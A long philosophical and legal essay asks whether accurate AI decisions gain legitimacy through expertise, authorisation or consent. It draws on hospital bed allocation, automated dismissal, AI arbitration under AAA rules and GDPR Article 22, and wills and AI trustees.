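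The two explanations have different implications if you later get excellent evidence that the stranger is right. If he lacked only your trust, he should now have authority. It seems more natural to say that you would be foolish to ignore him, but that he would have no complaint if you did. Star and Delmas could reply that authority doesn't require a right to complain, since they define practical authority very broadly, as authority about action rather than belief. An AI system could easily have authority in that sense. But a person would want to know whether anyone may hold her to what the system recommends about her, and this kind of authority would not settle that.

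### When knowing best does bind people

In a 2010 reply to Darwall, Raz accepted that an expert's opinion about what is good to do does not by itself satisfy the normal justification thesis. Expertise matters to authority when combined with another factor, such as people's need to coordinate or to draw a line that their reasons leave vague.

Darwall and Raz therefore agree that expertise is not enough to justify authority. Peter points out that they still disagree about whether it can be part of the justification, and she argues that it can. She imagines a flight attendant who panics in an emergency and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone off the plane safely. She denies that he has legitimate authority, because he does not know what he is doing.

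To explain how knowledge could bind anyone, she borrows David Enoch's distinction between pointing out a reason and activating one. Reminding a friend that it is his grandmother's birthday points out a reason he already had to call her. Stepping onto a crossing activates a driver's reason to stop, because it changes the situation. Advice usually works in the first way, while a directive can work in the second. For example, drivers have reason to keep to the same side, but they cannot coordinate by each thinking about which side to use. An authority that picks a side gives every driver a reason to use it.

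If an AI system sends half the occupants of a burning building to the north stairs and half to the south, each person has reason to go where it directs her, partly because the others are doing the same. Accuracy matters, because nobody would be bound to follow a plan that sent people into the smoke. But it also matters that people are following this particular plan, so a visitor whose phone showed a slightly better one would have no right to redirect the crowd.

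Few accurate outputs about individuals work like that. The report in the dismissal case is more like the birthday reminder. It may alert the manager to a reason to act, but she can still warn the employee or let the matter pass.

Peter also thinks that expertise is of limited use in politics. Questions about abortion, climate change or social services mix uncertain facts with contested values, and often nobody has an undisputed claim to know the answer. Authority then has to come from people's accountability to one another. For example, two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and agree to be bound by her ruling without believing that she will find out who is right.

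In the bed case, the doctors have good estimates of survival, but people reasonably disagree about whether to save the most lives or treat the sickest first. The estimates still affect who may legitimately decide. Peter holds that ignoring available expertise makes an authority less legitimate. If she is right, a hospital with fair rules and properly appointed decision-makers could weaken its claim to allocate beds by refusing to look at the estimates.

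### Telling whom to follow

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, treats an expert's authority as a way to correct the shortcomings of the person who obeys. In his example, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation herself but can direct another passenger through it. This second passenger already has a duty to help but doesn't know how, so he ought to do what the doctor orders because she orders it. The doctor needs no special insight into morality, because her orders bind him only if he has a duty to save the patient, and he can recognize that duty without her.

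A survival model might have the same conditional authority over the doctor in the bed case. If the hospital's rule is to save as many lives as possible, she should follow good estimates of what each option would do rather than her hunches, but the estimates give her no reason to adopt that rule.

An expert can make up for someone's poor judgment only if he can tell whom to follow. Viehoff states this condition in words, but a small calculation makes it clearer. Suppose a man decides rightly 75 per cent of the time on his own. A true expert would be right 90 per cent of the time, but he may pick an impostor who is right only half the time. If q is his chance of picking the expert, he will be right with probability

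0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

This is higher than 0.75 only if q is above 0.625. Even if the expert were never wrong, the person obeying would still need a q above 0.5. Better expertise makes it easier to benefit from obeying, but the person must still be fairly good at recognising it.

For many skills, you can recognize an expert without being one. You can judge whether shoes fit without being able to make them, and patients with different views about medicine can agree on which doctor cures more people. But you can check someone's record on moral questions only against your own moral judgment, so people with different convictions will pick different moral experts. Viehoff concludes that moral expertise normally cannot justify political authority, which has to bind nearly everyone in a community to the same directives. People could all follow one expert if they obeyed without asking who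 knows best, as small children obey their parents, but he thinks such a policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting.

The same difficulty would arise with AI systems. A hospital can compare models that predict survival by checking their predictions against who lived. But if it had to choose among five systems that rank patients by who deserves a bed, it could only pick the one whose rankings looked right to its own staff, and another hospital might pick a different one.

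Viehoff distinguishes a duty to obey someone because she is an expert from the practice of choosing experts for positions that carry authority whoever holds them. If the rules say that the wisest candidate should become a judge, but someone else is appointed by mistake, the person appointed is still the judge. Viehoff thinks voters and the designers of institutions may consider expertise even if experts have no claim to the posts. Accuracy can likewise be an excellent reason for a hospital to choose one system over another, but the chosen system has only the role that the hospital was entitled to give it.

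### Who decides, how, and for what ends

Stone and Mittelstadt deny that good judgment gives someone a right to decide. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern only how someone uses power. Expertise also concerns what the power is used for, because people delegate decisions to experts partly so that the experts will pursue the right objectives. In their view, none of these qualities explains why a particular person should hold the power.

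Their main example is the friend with the risky investments. You may not take over the friend's money, even though you would manage it better. They say that being better at chess, planning trips, or spotting the fastest supermarket queue doesn't give you the right to decide for others either. A person can also have the right to decide without deciding well or fairly. For example, a girl may choose her birthday dinner even if her brother would prefer something else.

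Raz's defenders can reasonably answer that people value managing their own money, so the independence condition fails and you have no authority over your friend. The same is true of her chess moves and her holidays. The examples therefore show only that good judgment gives no right to decide matters that people have a strong interest in deciding for themselves.

A different version is harder for Raz. Suppose the friend is a trustee, and the money she is wasting belongs to her nephew. Her interest in making her own mistakes now counts for little. If she also knows that you would do better, she may have a duty to follow your instructions, as Raz's conditions suggest. But if she refuses, you may not log in to the account and move the money yourself. You would have to ask a court to replace her, and the court might appoint somebody else.

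Authority in Raz's sense is a power to give people duties, and it must serve the people it instructs. Power over people is broader. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) describes how someone can exercise power over a person by changing her prospects or options, or by influencing what she believes and wants. Many automated decisions change people's prospects without instructing them. The employee who loses her job and the patient who does not get the bed are not told to do anything. If the system instructs anyone, it instructs the manager or the doctor. So even if Raz is right and the doctor ought to follow the system, it does not follow that she or the hospital was entitled to decide about the patient.

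A defender of Raz could say that patients have reasons too, such as a duty not to take treatment that someone else needs more, and that the system helps them act on that duty. This is plausible for some patients in a public hospital, but much less so for the employee, who has no duty to be dismissed.

The system itself might also hold power. Lazar thinks it very likely does if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. If a hospital's managers can overrule or switch off a ranking model, the model is a tool for using their power, and the managers are the ones who need the entitlement.

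Stone and Mittelstadt are therefore right about the friend, but their general claim is too strong. How well someone decides can help determine who gets the right to decide, as when a court chooses a new trustee. Someone who decides badly can also lose that right. They accept this, since they allow that a body may hold its power on condition that it acts fairly and for proper purposes. But the power does not pass automatically to whoever is most accurate in any of these cases.

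### Permissible acts and legitimate power

Even if accuracy gives no entitlement to decide, large gains in accuracy might make up for not having one. Star and Delmas quote an example from Raz in which someone knocks out people who have a dangerous disease and locks them up to protect the public. In the circumstances, his act is justified and permissible all things considered. But he has no legitimate authority over the sick, because an emergency that excuses an act does not give him a right to rule them.

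Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that a justification for a decision can show that the decision was permissible, but not that the right person made it or that the procedure was proper.

Suppose forty patients need hospital beds on the night of an earthquake, and nobody can reach the managers. A nurse finds that a research model, which nobody has approved for this use, ranks the patients far better than the exhausted staff can. If using it would save ten lives, she may well be right to do so, and it would be absurd to stop her over a missing approval. A month later the model is just as accurate, but the managers can be reached, and the emergency no longer excuses using it without their approval.

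Stone and Mittelstadt say that a moral complaint can remain even when the ends are good and the methods careful. A patient who did not get a bed that night could accept that the nurse acted rightly and still object if the hospital kept using the model without authority. They think consent might answer such a complaint when little is at stake, but that democratic authorisation is more promising for serious decisions.

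They also write that people must accept inaccuracy in order to have legitimate power, although they go on to look for ways to avoid this. Taken as a general rule, this conflicts with their own view that the apartheid state could justifiably enforce its law against murder. If preventing murders can justify force by an illegitimate state, then saving enough patients can justify a hospital's use of an unauthorised ranking. No formula determines how many patients are enough. Saving one extra patient in ten thousand decisions is a weak reason to bypass the people entitled to decide, but saving ten in a single night is a very strong one.

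However, the people entitled to decide can usually authorise the accurate system, so hospitals seldom have to choose between accuracy and entitlement. Stone and Mittelstadt offer insurance as a model. Legislators and regulators set the conditions for selling it, and insurers calculate the premiums. Suppose a system would save 50 more patients a year than doctors do without it, and approval takes a month. Using the system during that month would save about four more patients than waiting would. That might justify using it while approval is pending, but it would not justify never seeking approval.

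Authorising an AI system to make a decision might not always make that decision legitimate. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) takes up Engin and Hand's idea of a "Non-Delegable Core", a class of governing decisions that are legitimate only if a human makes them, because a system cannot bear responsibility, however good its outputs. If such decisions exist, no official is entitled to delegate them to a system.

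The hardest case is when the people entitled to decide look at the evidence and reject the system, perhaps for a bad reason, with all 50 lives at stake every year. They have a right to refuse, but refusing may still be unwise, and it may even wrong the patients if, as some legal scholars argue, people have a right to a good machine decision. A doctor who secretly follows the system might save lives and act permissibly, but she would be making a decision that belonged to the hospital. If the hospital found out, her results would be a reason to forgive her and reconsider the refusal, but they would not show that the decision had been hers to make.

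## What consent to an AI decision can authorise

A hospital can hand some decisions to a system because they are the hospital's to make. People can also hand over their own decisions by agreeing in advance to accept someone else's answer.

Suppose Ana and Ben own a bakery together and want to end their partnership. They agree that Ana will buy Ben's half at whatever price a particular valuer names, and the valuer says £210,000. Ben then finds a better valuer, who shows convincingly that the half is worth £230,000. Ana still owes £210,000. Without the agreement, neither valuation would have obliged her to pay anything.

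The valuer's skill was a good reason to choose her, but the duty to pay comes from what Ana and Ben promised each other. They could have bound themselves to a coin toss between two prices, even though a coin has no skill. A model could therefore take the valuer's place without anyone having to decide whether a machine can hold authority, because Ana would owe the money to Ben, not to the model.

### What makes consent valid

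Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed and voluntary. Lawyers and doctors also ask whether the person had the capacity to consent, what exactly she agreed to, and whether she can withdraw her consent.

A loan applicant who accepts a notice saying "we may use automated tools" has not agreed that a model will decide. She needs to know that it will, roughly what information it uses, and what she can do if it refuses her. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest she arguably also needs to know about the training data and how the lender built the model into its procedures. That seems too demanding. Patients validly agree to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it works, and Ana and Ben can't inspect the valuer's reasoning. The applicant has to understand what she is giving up and what she risks, and a well-calibrated model makes the risks easier to explain.

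A loan applicant's consent to a decision by an AI model is voluntary if she has a reasonable alternative, such as another lender where staff make the decisions. If every lender she can reach uses the same model, she can only agree or go without a loan.

Capacity concerns the person's state of mind when she agrees. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on whether someone can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If a feverish, confused patient nods when a doctor asks whether the system should choose her treatment, she has not authorised it to do so, however accurately it assesses her illness. But capacity varies with the decision. A patient may be too exhausted to compare two cancer drugs but still able to choose who should compare them for her.

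The scope of an agreement matters most in disputes. Suppose a homeowner and a builder agree to let a model decide what some extra tiling should cost. The model sets a price and adds, correctly, that the builder owes the homeowner £3,000 for finishing late. The builder has to accept the tiling price. The homeowner can use the finding about lateness as evidence in a claim for the £3,000, but the builder never agreed to let the model settle that claim.

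The power to withdraw differs between cases. A patient who agreed that a system would choose her treatment can refuse what it chooses, and the doctor must then stop. The builder can't pull out once he sees that the price is low, because the homeowner gave up her own right to argue in exchange for his. So even valid consent doesn't let an output fully settle a treatment while the patient can still refuse it. (Whether her earlier agreement counts once she can no longer speak is a question about changes of mind.)

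### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Ana and Ben gave actual consent because each said yes. Consent is tacit when silence or conduct counts as a yes. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who announces a new time for a board meeting and asks for objections. If nobody objects, all the board members have consented, provided they knew what silence would mean, had time to object, and could have objected without serious consequences.

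An app that tells customers they accept automated decisions "by continuing to use this service" usually fails that test. Most customers don't know they are being asked for consent, and they may lose their account if they object. David Hume argued similarly in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship asleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

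Hypothetical consent is what someone would have said if asked. Justifying a decision about a person by citing a model's prediction that she would have agreed is an appeal to hypothetical consent. The prediction is a reason to believe she would have agreed, but even a perfect model can't make it true that she did.

Ronald Dworkin thought the difference between actual and hypothetical consent was decisive. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all." Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, not knowing its value, and learned on Tuesday that it was worth far more. The fact that he would have accepted on Monday would not entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The example also shows that a claim that someone "would have agreed" is incomplete unless it specifies when and with what knowledge. An accurate model could predict that he would accept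 on Monday but refuse on Tuesday, and someone would still have to decide which answer mattered.

The same difficulty arises for groups. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss systems that use language models to predict how people would rate statements about policy, as well as proposals to simulate whole citizens' assemblies. They argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedures used to represent it, so these predictions and simulations may guide a public but should not bind it. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews one voter and then decides who will govern.

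Their argument is weaker when applied to one person and one precise question, because there may be a definite answer she would have given. The better objection is that she should have been the one to give it.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (David Enoch, 2017) defends a role for hypothetical consent by distinguishing having the last word on one's life from living in line with one's deepest commitments. What someone would have agreed to can't replace having the last word, but it may matter a great deal to living by those commitments. For instance, doctors treating an unconscious patient should care whether he would have refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds. This seems right, but it gives accurate predictions only a limited role. The doctors already have the task of treating him, and they can use the prediction to do so with respect for him, but they should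 ask him instead if he is awake.

### Estlund's normative consent

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund offers another way to bind people who never agreed. Some consent is void, for example when someone signs at gunpoint, and Estlund argues that a refusal can be void too. If it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, the refusal has no effect, and the person who refused comes under that authority as if he had consented. Estlund calls this normative consent.

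In Estlund's example, a flight attendant takes charge after a crash and tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says so that they can help the injured. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is under her authority anyway, because he ought to have accepted it.

One objection is that consent isn't needed to explain why Joe must follow her instructions. He already has a duty to help the injured, and that duty requires him to follow her instructions if he can't help otherwise. It is also odd for a wrongful refusal to have the same effect as consent. If a man promises his brother a loan and then wrongly refuses to hand it over, the brother may not take the money from the man's wallet. Estlund can answer that his idea concerns only authority and doesn't license others to use a person's body or take their property. But then, like Raz's theory, it doesn't cover the bed case or the dismissal case, because nobody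 is instructing the patient or the employee.

Normative consent depends on what a person ought to accept, not on what they would have agreed to. If Joe ought to accept the flight attendant's authority, he is bound by it even if we could predict perfectly that he would refuse. Likewise, a perfect prediction that a borrower would accept doesn't bind her if she is free to refuse. To rely on normative consent, a company would have to show that its customers do wrong by refusing to let a model decide about them, which few companies could do.

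### Why consent fails when the stakes are high

Stone and Mittelstadt find that consent can at best justify automated decisions with low stakes. People often don't know that a system is being used on them, so they can't consent to it. Those who do know may not understand it, and many can't avoid it. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use a risk tool, an applicant may find that every firm in a sector uses similar software, and the only school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so a consent standard would leave them the most exposed to illegitimate power.

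Better systems would not remove all of these obstacles to consent. Telling people that a system is in use requires only an honest notice. Explanations may improve, but Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some people will never understand the systems well enough. If the comparison with anaesthetics is right, most people don't need to understand them.

People may have even fewer alternatives to AI decisions as models improve. Suppose one lender keeps human loan officers while its rivals adopt a very accurate model. The rivals can identify the safest borrowers and offer them lower rates. The first lender is left with riskier customers, loses money, and eventually buys the model too. A law could require lenders to keep offering human decisions at the same price, but the model's accuracy would give them no reason to do so voluntarily.

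The argument from alternatives faces a difficulty, however, because a patient with a burst appendix can validly consent to surgery even though she has no acceptable alternative. The likely explanation is that the surgeon is offering everything he reasonably can, and she lacks other options because of her illness. A lender that could cheaply offer a human decision but won't is using the applicant's need for money to get her agreement. If a human decision would be ruinously expensive or much worse for applicants, the lender looks more like the surgeon. Accuracy can therefore matter to consent, because it affects which alternatives a decision-maker owes people, but this doesn't help in the defendant's case, since the court never asked for consent.

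### Decisions that fall on someone else

Ana and Ben can agree to be bound by a valuer's price, but they can't agree that the valuer will also set the rent their landlord must accept, because the landlord hasn't agreed to be bound.

This rules out consent as a basis for many decisions about scarce goods. In the bed case, patient A may agree to let the survival model decide, perhaps because he expects to get the bed. If he does, his agreement doesn't justify the decision to patient B. Both could agree before either knew the estimates, which would make the case more like the bakery, but two critically ill people can rarely negotiate, and neither of them owns the bed. In the dismissal case, a contract between the company and its software supplier can't authorise anything against the employee. Only her own agreement could, and she probably signed it when she needed the job.

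Parents' authority to consent to treatment for a young child comes from their role as parents and carries a duty to act in the child's interests. It does not rest on any consent by the child, so this case is not an exception.

### Consent under Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Explicit consent from the person is one of three exceptions in Article 22(2). The others cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

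Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people may withdraw it at any time. Philosophers set similar conditions for valid consent. A bank that turns away everyone who won't agree to an automated decision will struggle to show that its customers consented freely.

The contract exception is easier for the bank to meet, because the customer has to want the loan but need not agree to an automated decision. The data protection authorities therefore interpreted "necessary" narrowly in guidelines they adopted in 2018, under which the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let companies use the exception even where a human could take the decision. The existing text stays in force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt that change. If they do, a bank could often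 automate the decision because the borrower wants a loan, and companies would have less reason to ask for consent.

Under both exceptions, the person keeps the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In the dismissal example, her consent can make the output a default but not a final determination.

### Arbitration by agreement

In arbitration, parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and participation is voluntary.

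Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to a preliminary decision by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. The arbitrator may rewrite any part of the draft, so the parties agree to less than the rules' name suggests. They check the AI's summary of their claims, but the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* confirms that they do not see its draft award, so they can't tell how much of the final award the arbitrator wrote.

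The arrangement otherwise meets the conditions of consent fairly well. If the respondent declines, the claimant gets the $2,500 fee back, and a case that the parties had already agreed to bring to the AAA goes to ordinary arbitration. Ordinary arbitration takes 60 to 75 days instead of 30 to 45, according to the AAA's figures in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The parties can agree to take the case off the platform, but neither can do so alone just because it expects to lose. They can also choose at the start to receive only an advisory award. The respondent has ten business days to agree and reply, but the case proceeds "even if no response is filed", so the rules leave it unclear whether a respondent who never answers has accepted the AI.

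In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. One party can run a dispute through it without the other, and the result is not binding. Even if a builder got exactly the decision that the AI arbitrator would have drafted, it would not oblige the homeowner to pay him, because she has not agreed to be bound by it and no arbitrator has signed it.

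Commentators disagree about whether parties can agree to arbitration with no human involved. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) describes Arbitrus.ai, a planned AI arbitration service for private disputes under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 US statute that makes arbitration agreements enforceable. Szalai, in *Stranger Disputes*, concludes that the act would make an AI arbitrator's award binding. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that under the act as it stands, courts cannot enforce an award made without human involvement. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that the act basically requires courts to enforce agreements according to their terms, but she thought enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

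Szalai also points out that companies could easily write AI arbitrators into their contracts. The AAA expects its own tool to reach consumer and employment cases eventually. A builder and a property developer can bargain over how to settle their disputes, but a new employee usually signs what the employer gives her.

Arbitrators who use AI without telling the parties raise the opposite problem, because the parties may have agreed to have a person decide. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* lists five sets of institutional guidelines against arbitrators delegating the decision. It traces the principle partly to the New York Convention, under which courts may refuse to enforce a foreign award if the procedure departed from what the parties agreed. That objection would hold even if the AI's reasoning were flawless, but the cases so far haven't properly tested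 it. A Quebec court annulled an award in April 2026 because the arbitrator had delegated part of his power to AI, but the award also rested mostly on sources that did not exist, according to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*. In LaPaglia v. Valve, the claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case, but a federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction.

California does not treat two companies' agreement as enough to let a machine decide their dispute. From 1 January 2027, an arbitrator there may not delegate any part of the decision-making process to generative AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). In *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators*, Reed Smith read an earlier version of the bill as keeping the AAA's tool out of California-based arbitrations,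 even though a human finalises every award. The law may not survive a challenge in full, since the law professor David Horton warned in Bloomberg Government that federal arbitration law could override a categorical state ban.

A state still has a reasonable case for setting such limits. The winner of an arbitration can ask a court to enforce the award, and the court will use public force to collect the money. Ana and Ben's agreement can settle what they owe each other, but it can't oblige the state to enforce an AI's decision.

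## Inheritance and the difference between a wish and a will

Ana needed Ben's agreement before a valuer's price could bind them both, but a person can make a will without anyone else's agreement, because he can decide alone who gets his property when he dies.

Suppose the man in the will case signed the will naming his sister in 2019, but by 2026 he wanted his carer to inherit instead. He told friends so and looked up solicitors, but never rang one. From his messages, the model correctly infers that on the day he died he wanted the carer to inherit. This inference is a better guide to his wishes than the will, and seven years more recent, but the executor must still pay the sister.

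### Describing a wish and making a gift

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. One of his examples in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) comes from a will: "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother." A man who signs that sentence in front of witnesses is giving the watch away, with effect from his death, rather than reporting a wish. If he has only one witness, the gift may be void, but the sentence isn't false.

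Making a will, like resigning from a job, is an act that changes people's rights because someone performs it. An employee who has firmly decided to resign still has her job until she gives notice. If a friend truthfully tells the manager about her decision, she still hasn't resigned. The model's output is like the friend's report. It correctly describes what the man wanted, but he never gave the carer anything, and the description can't make the gift for him.

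People have good reason to want this gap between wishing and doing. A man can be furious with his sister for a month and tell everyone she will get nothing, knowing that he hasn't changed anything yet. If sincere wishes transferred property on their own, he would lose that freedom, and a better model would make things worse by detecting wishes he had told no one about. Counting only settled wishes would help, but someone would have to decide how firm a wish must be, and signing a will lets a person decide that for himself.

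The man's failure to sign a new will was less clearly a choice. Aksoy (2022), in *Audiovisual Wills*, cites a British study in which the most common reason for dying without a will, at 42 per cent, was that people "hadn't got around to it". Another 30 per cent had never thought about making one. Aksoy also blames procrastination and a bias towards leaving things as they are. The old will is therefore poor evidence that the man still wanted his sister to inherit. But the executor pays her because her brother left her the estate and never revoked the gift, not because he infers that her brother still wanted her to have it.

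### What writing, signatures and witnesses are for

Lawyers call the steps for making a valid will formalities. They are essentially the same throughout the common-law world (Hall, Cockburn and colleagues, 2025, *Risks, Benefits, Opportunities, and Electronic Formalities in the Law of Wills*). The will must be in writing, and the testator, the person making it, must sign it or acknowledge his signature in front of at least two independent witnesses, who then sign in his presence. Many civil-law countries instead accept a will that the testator wrote by hand or made before a notary.

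In *Classification of Gratuitous Transfers* (1941), Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson attributed three functions to formalities: evidence, ritual and protection. Lon Fuller described another, channelling, in his article on contracts, *Consideration and Form* (1941), and John Langbein applied it to wills in 1975. An accurate model could take over some of these functions much better than others.

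The model's output is most useful as evidence. Hall and colleagues point out that people may tell different relatives different things about their plans, and that others can easily misrepresent what someone said once that person is dead. By assumption, the model is accurate despite these problems. A court would still need proof that it was accurate about this man, which could require experts and a hearing, whereas a will that follows the formalities usually goes through probate, the official process of confirming it, as routine paperwork. A signature is also evidence that the testator had finished deciding, which an accurate report of a wish may not show.

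Having to find two witnesses and sign a will in front of them makes a person stop and ask himself whether he means it. A report that reaches the executor after the death comes too late for that. A year earlier, the same model could have prompted the man to consider changing his will and booked him an appointment with a solicitor, which would have helped him and the carer far more than a perfect report did.

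Protection matters here because the person who stands to gain is his carer. Independent witnesses make it harder for someone to pressure or trick a testator. Even if it is true that he wanted the carer to inherit, she may have spent two years falsely telling him that his sister was stealing from him. California generally presumes fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult makes a will in favour of a carer who is looking after him at the time. But witnesses are a weak safeguard, since they may see the testator for only ten minutes. Gulliver and Tilson themselves doubted that protection could justify the formalities in modern conditions. A model with years of his messages might notice manipulation that two witnesses would miss, but it would then have to be right about both what he wanted and how he came to want it.

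Channelling means that a standard form lets courts, banks and executors recognise a will without investigating what each person meant. A state could presumably create a standard form for AI reports too, but Nevada's experience with electronic wills is discouraging. Its law required specific software, and Hall and colleagues report that this made the wills too expensive and kept uptake low. A bigger problem is that no will would be final if an accurate report could displace it. Disappointed relatives would have a reason to commission reports, and the executor couldn't safely distribute the estate until they had all given up.

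The formalities also fix the moment at which the testator must have testamentary capacity. Under the traditional English test, from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), he must understand that he is making a will, roughly what he owns, and who has a claim on him, and no disorder of the mind may distort his choice. A lawyer who has doubts can question him or call a doctor before he signs. If the man merely wished for the carer to inherit, he may have wanted this both when he was lucid and when he was confused, but he never made the gift, so there is no set moment at which to assess his capacity.

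### When courts accept informal wills

Courts sometimes enforce a will that breaks the formal rules. The harmless-error rule in section 2-503 of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that US states can adopt, lets a court treat a defective document as a will if there is clear and convincing evidence that the dead person intended it to be their will.

The Michigan Court of Appeals applied the state's version of the rule in *In re Estate of Horton* (2018). Duane Horton, who was 21, took his own life and left a handwritten journal entry saying that his final note was on his phone. The note was a typed farewell that said who should have his property and ended with his full name. No witness had signed it. His mother, who would have inherited if he had left no will, contested it, but the court accepted it as his will.

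*Re Nichol* (2017), a case from Queensland, Australia, concerned an unsent text message that a man wrote to his brother before taking his own life. It left his house and pension savings to the brother and a nephew, and included the words "my will". His widow argued that he had not sent it because he had not made up his mind. The judge thought he had held it back to avoid alerting his brother, and accepted the message as his will. Hall and colleagues note that Queensland's courts can also accept a video of someone speaking, while British Columbia's similar rule covers only data that a person can read.

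England may go the same way. In *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that courts be able to recognise wills that don't meet the formal requirements, and that the law allow electronic wills.

These cases support the carer's position. If a judge overlooks the lack of a signature and witnesses because she knows what the dead man meant, then his intention seems to be what matters, and an accurate model is excellent evidence of it.

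But the courts had to establish two intentions: who the man wanted to have his property, and that he meant this particular note or message to give it to them. A New Jersey case, *In re Probate of Will and Codicil of Macool* (2010), shows the difference. Louise Macool gave her lawyer a handwritten note of the changes she wanted, including a gift to a niece, and he prepared a draft. She died about an hour after leaving his office, without reading the draft. The court did not doubt that she had wanted to change her will, but it rejected the draft because the harmless-error rule required proof that she had reviewed the document and given it her final assent.

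The model's report in the will case has a weaker claim to be a will than Macool's draft, because the man never asked for it. The harmless-error rule lets courts excuse mistakes in making a will, but he never tried to make one. If he had asked the model to summarise his wishes, read the summary, and typed "Yes, treat that as my will," a court in Michigan or Queensland might well accept the exchange as a will, but it would do so because he typed that sentence.

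Macool's niece lost her gift because of an hour, and it is hard to believe that her aunt would have refused to sign. The best defence of this result is that living people need to know that they have changed nothing until they act, and that heirs and executors need an answer that doesn't depend on predicting a signature. It would be absurd to defend it as respect for Macool's wishes, and reasonable people could think that certainty doesn't justify the niece's loss. The carer's case is weaker, because the man had time to act and never even rang a solicitor.

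### Drafting a will and interpreting one

An AI system could draft a will, interpret an unclear one, exercise a discretion that a will grants, or replace the will altogether. Who could authorize it depends on the task.

A system that drafts a will needs no standing, because the testator makes the draft his own by signing it. Speirs (2025), in *Code as Counselor*, describes American online services that charge between nothing and $399 and can produce the documents in as little as twenty minutes. Estate-planning lawyers normally charge $500 to $2,000, but they also watch how the client behaves to assess capacity and notice undue influence. Speirs argues that software can do neither, and a flawless draft would not make up for that.

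Peters (2026), in *Generated Wills and Responsible AI Use in Estate Law*, proposes that a will written wholly with AI should disclose that fact and include the prompt, along with a list of the risks signed by the testator. The prompt seems the most valuable of these, because it preserves, in the testator's own words, what he asked for. He doesn't have to write any of the will himself, but he does have to intend it as his will. So even if Rabanos and Spaić are right that legislation can exist without an author's intention, it doesn't follow that a will can.

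An accurate model has a larger role when a court must interpret a will. In *ZombAIs*, Schafer (2010) imagines a man who leaves his property to "my grandchildren" and whose son turns out to have a child the family never knew about. A judge would have to guess whether the man meant to include that child. Schafer proposes that people train a system on their own values while they are alive. The owner would answer standard questions, such as whether nature matters more than nurture, or whether he would save a relative or a friend from a burning building. The system would then produce answers to new problems, and he would correct them until he thought it good enough to represent him. After his death, a court could ask it about the grandchild.

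In Schafer's design, the owner's approval is the only test of a correct answer. He thinks the system would already succeed if it could predict better than a judge who never knew the owner how the owner would have read their own will. He considered whether the law should treat the system as a representative of the dead, but preferred to see it as a new way of recording a person's wishes.

A testator could give such a system standing by naming it in his will as the source to consult about unclear words. If he didn't, the court would decide whether to consider its output. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on contracts, warns that a judge who privately asks a model what the parties intended has in effect commissioned an expert report that neither side can cross-examine. It recommends that the judge tell the parties beforehand which model, prompt and settings she will use, or give the task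 to a neutral expert. The same advice would suit a dispute over a will.

However, interpreting the will doesn't help the carer. Hall and colleagues note that the writing requirement excludes other evidence of the dead person's intentions, except to interpret the words of the will. A phrase like "my grandchildren" may need interpreting, but the man had only one sister, so a model that read "my sister" as "my carer" would be rewriting the will.

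Schafer saw two limits to his idea. It assumes that a person's values stay the same, which he called highly unrealistic, and a society may not want to give its dead so much control. A later chapter, *On Living and Undead Wills* (Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja, 2020), describes a system that keeps learning after its owner dies, and develops the idea of "family AIs". More learning might keep the answers up to date, but it also takes them further from anything the owner approved. Thirty years after the owner's death, the system could accurately report what he would have thought about events he never saw. His heirs would then be relying more on a decision-maker he had appointed than on a record of his wishes.

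### An AI trustee

People often use their wills to leave decisions to someone else. A grandmother may put money in a trust and let the trustees decide which grandchild needs it most. The person who sets up a trust is called the settlor, and lawyers have wondered for some time whether a machine could decide as the settlor would have. *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee* recounts a 2012 proposal to build a "virtual clone trustee" from observation and personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblot test. According to McGuireWoods, an American law firm, two of its partners wrote about a "settlor-trained" AI trustee in May 2025.

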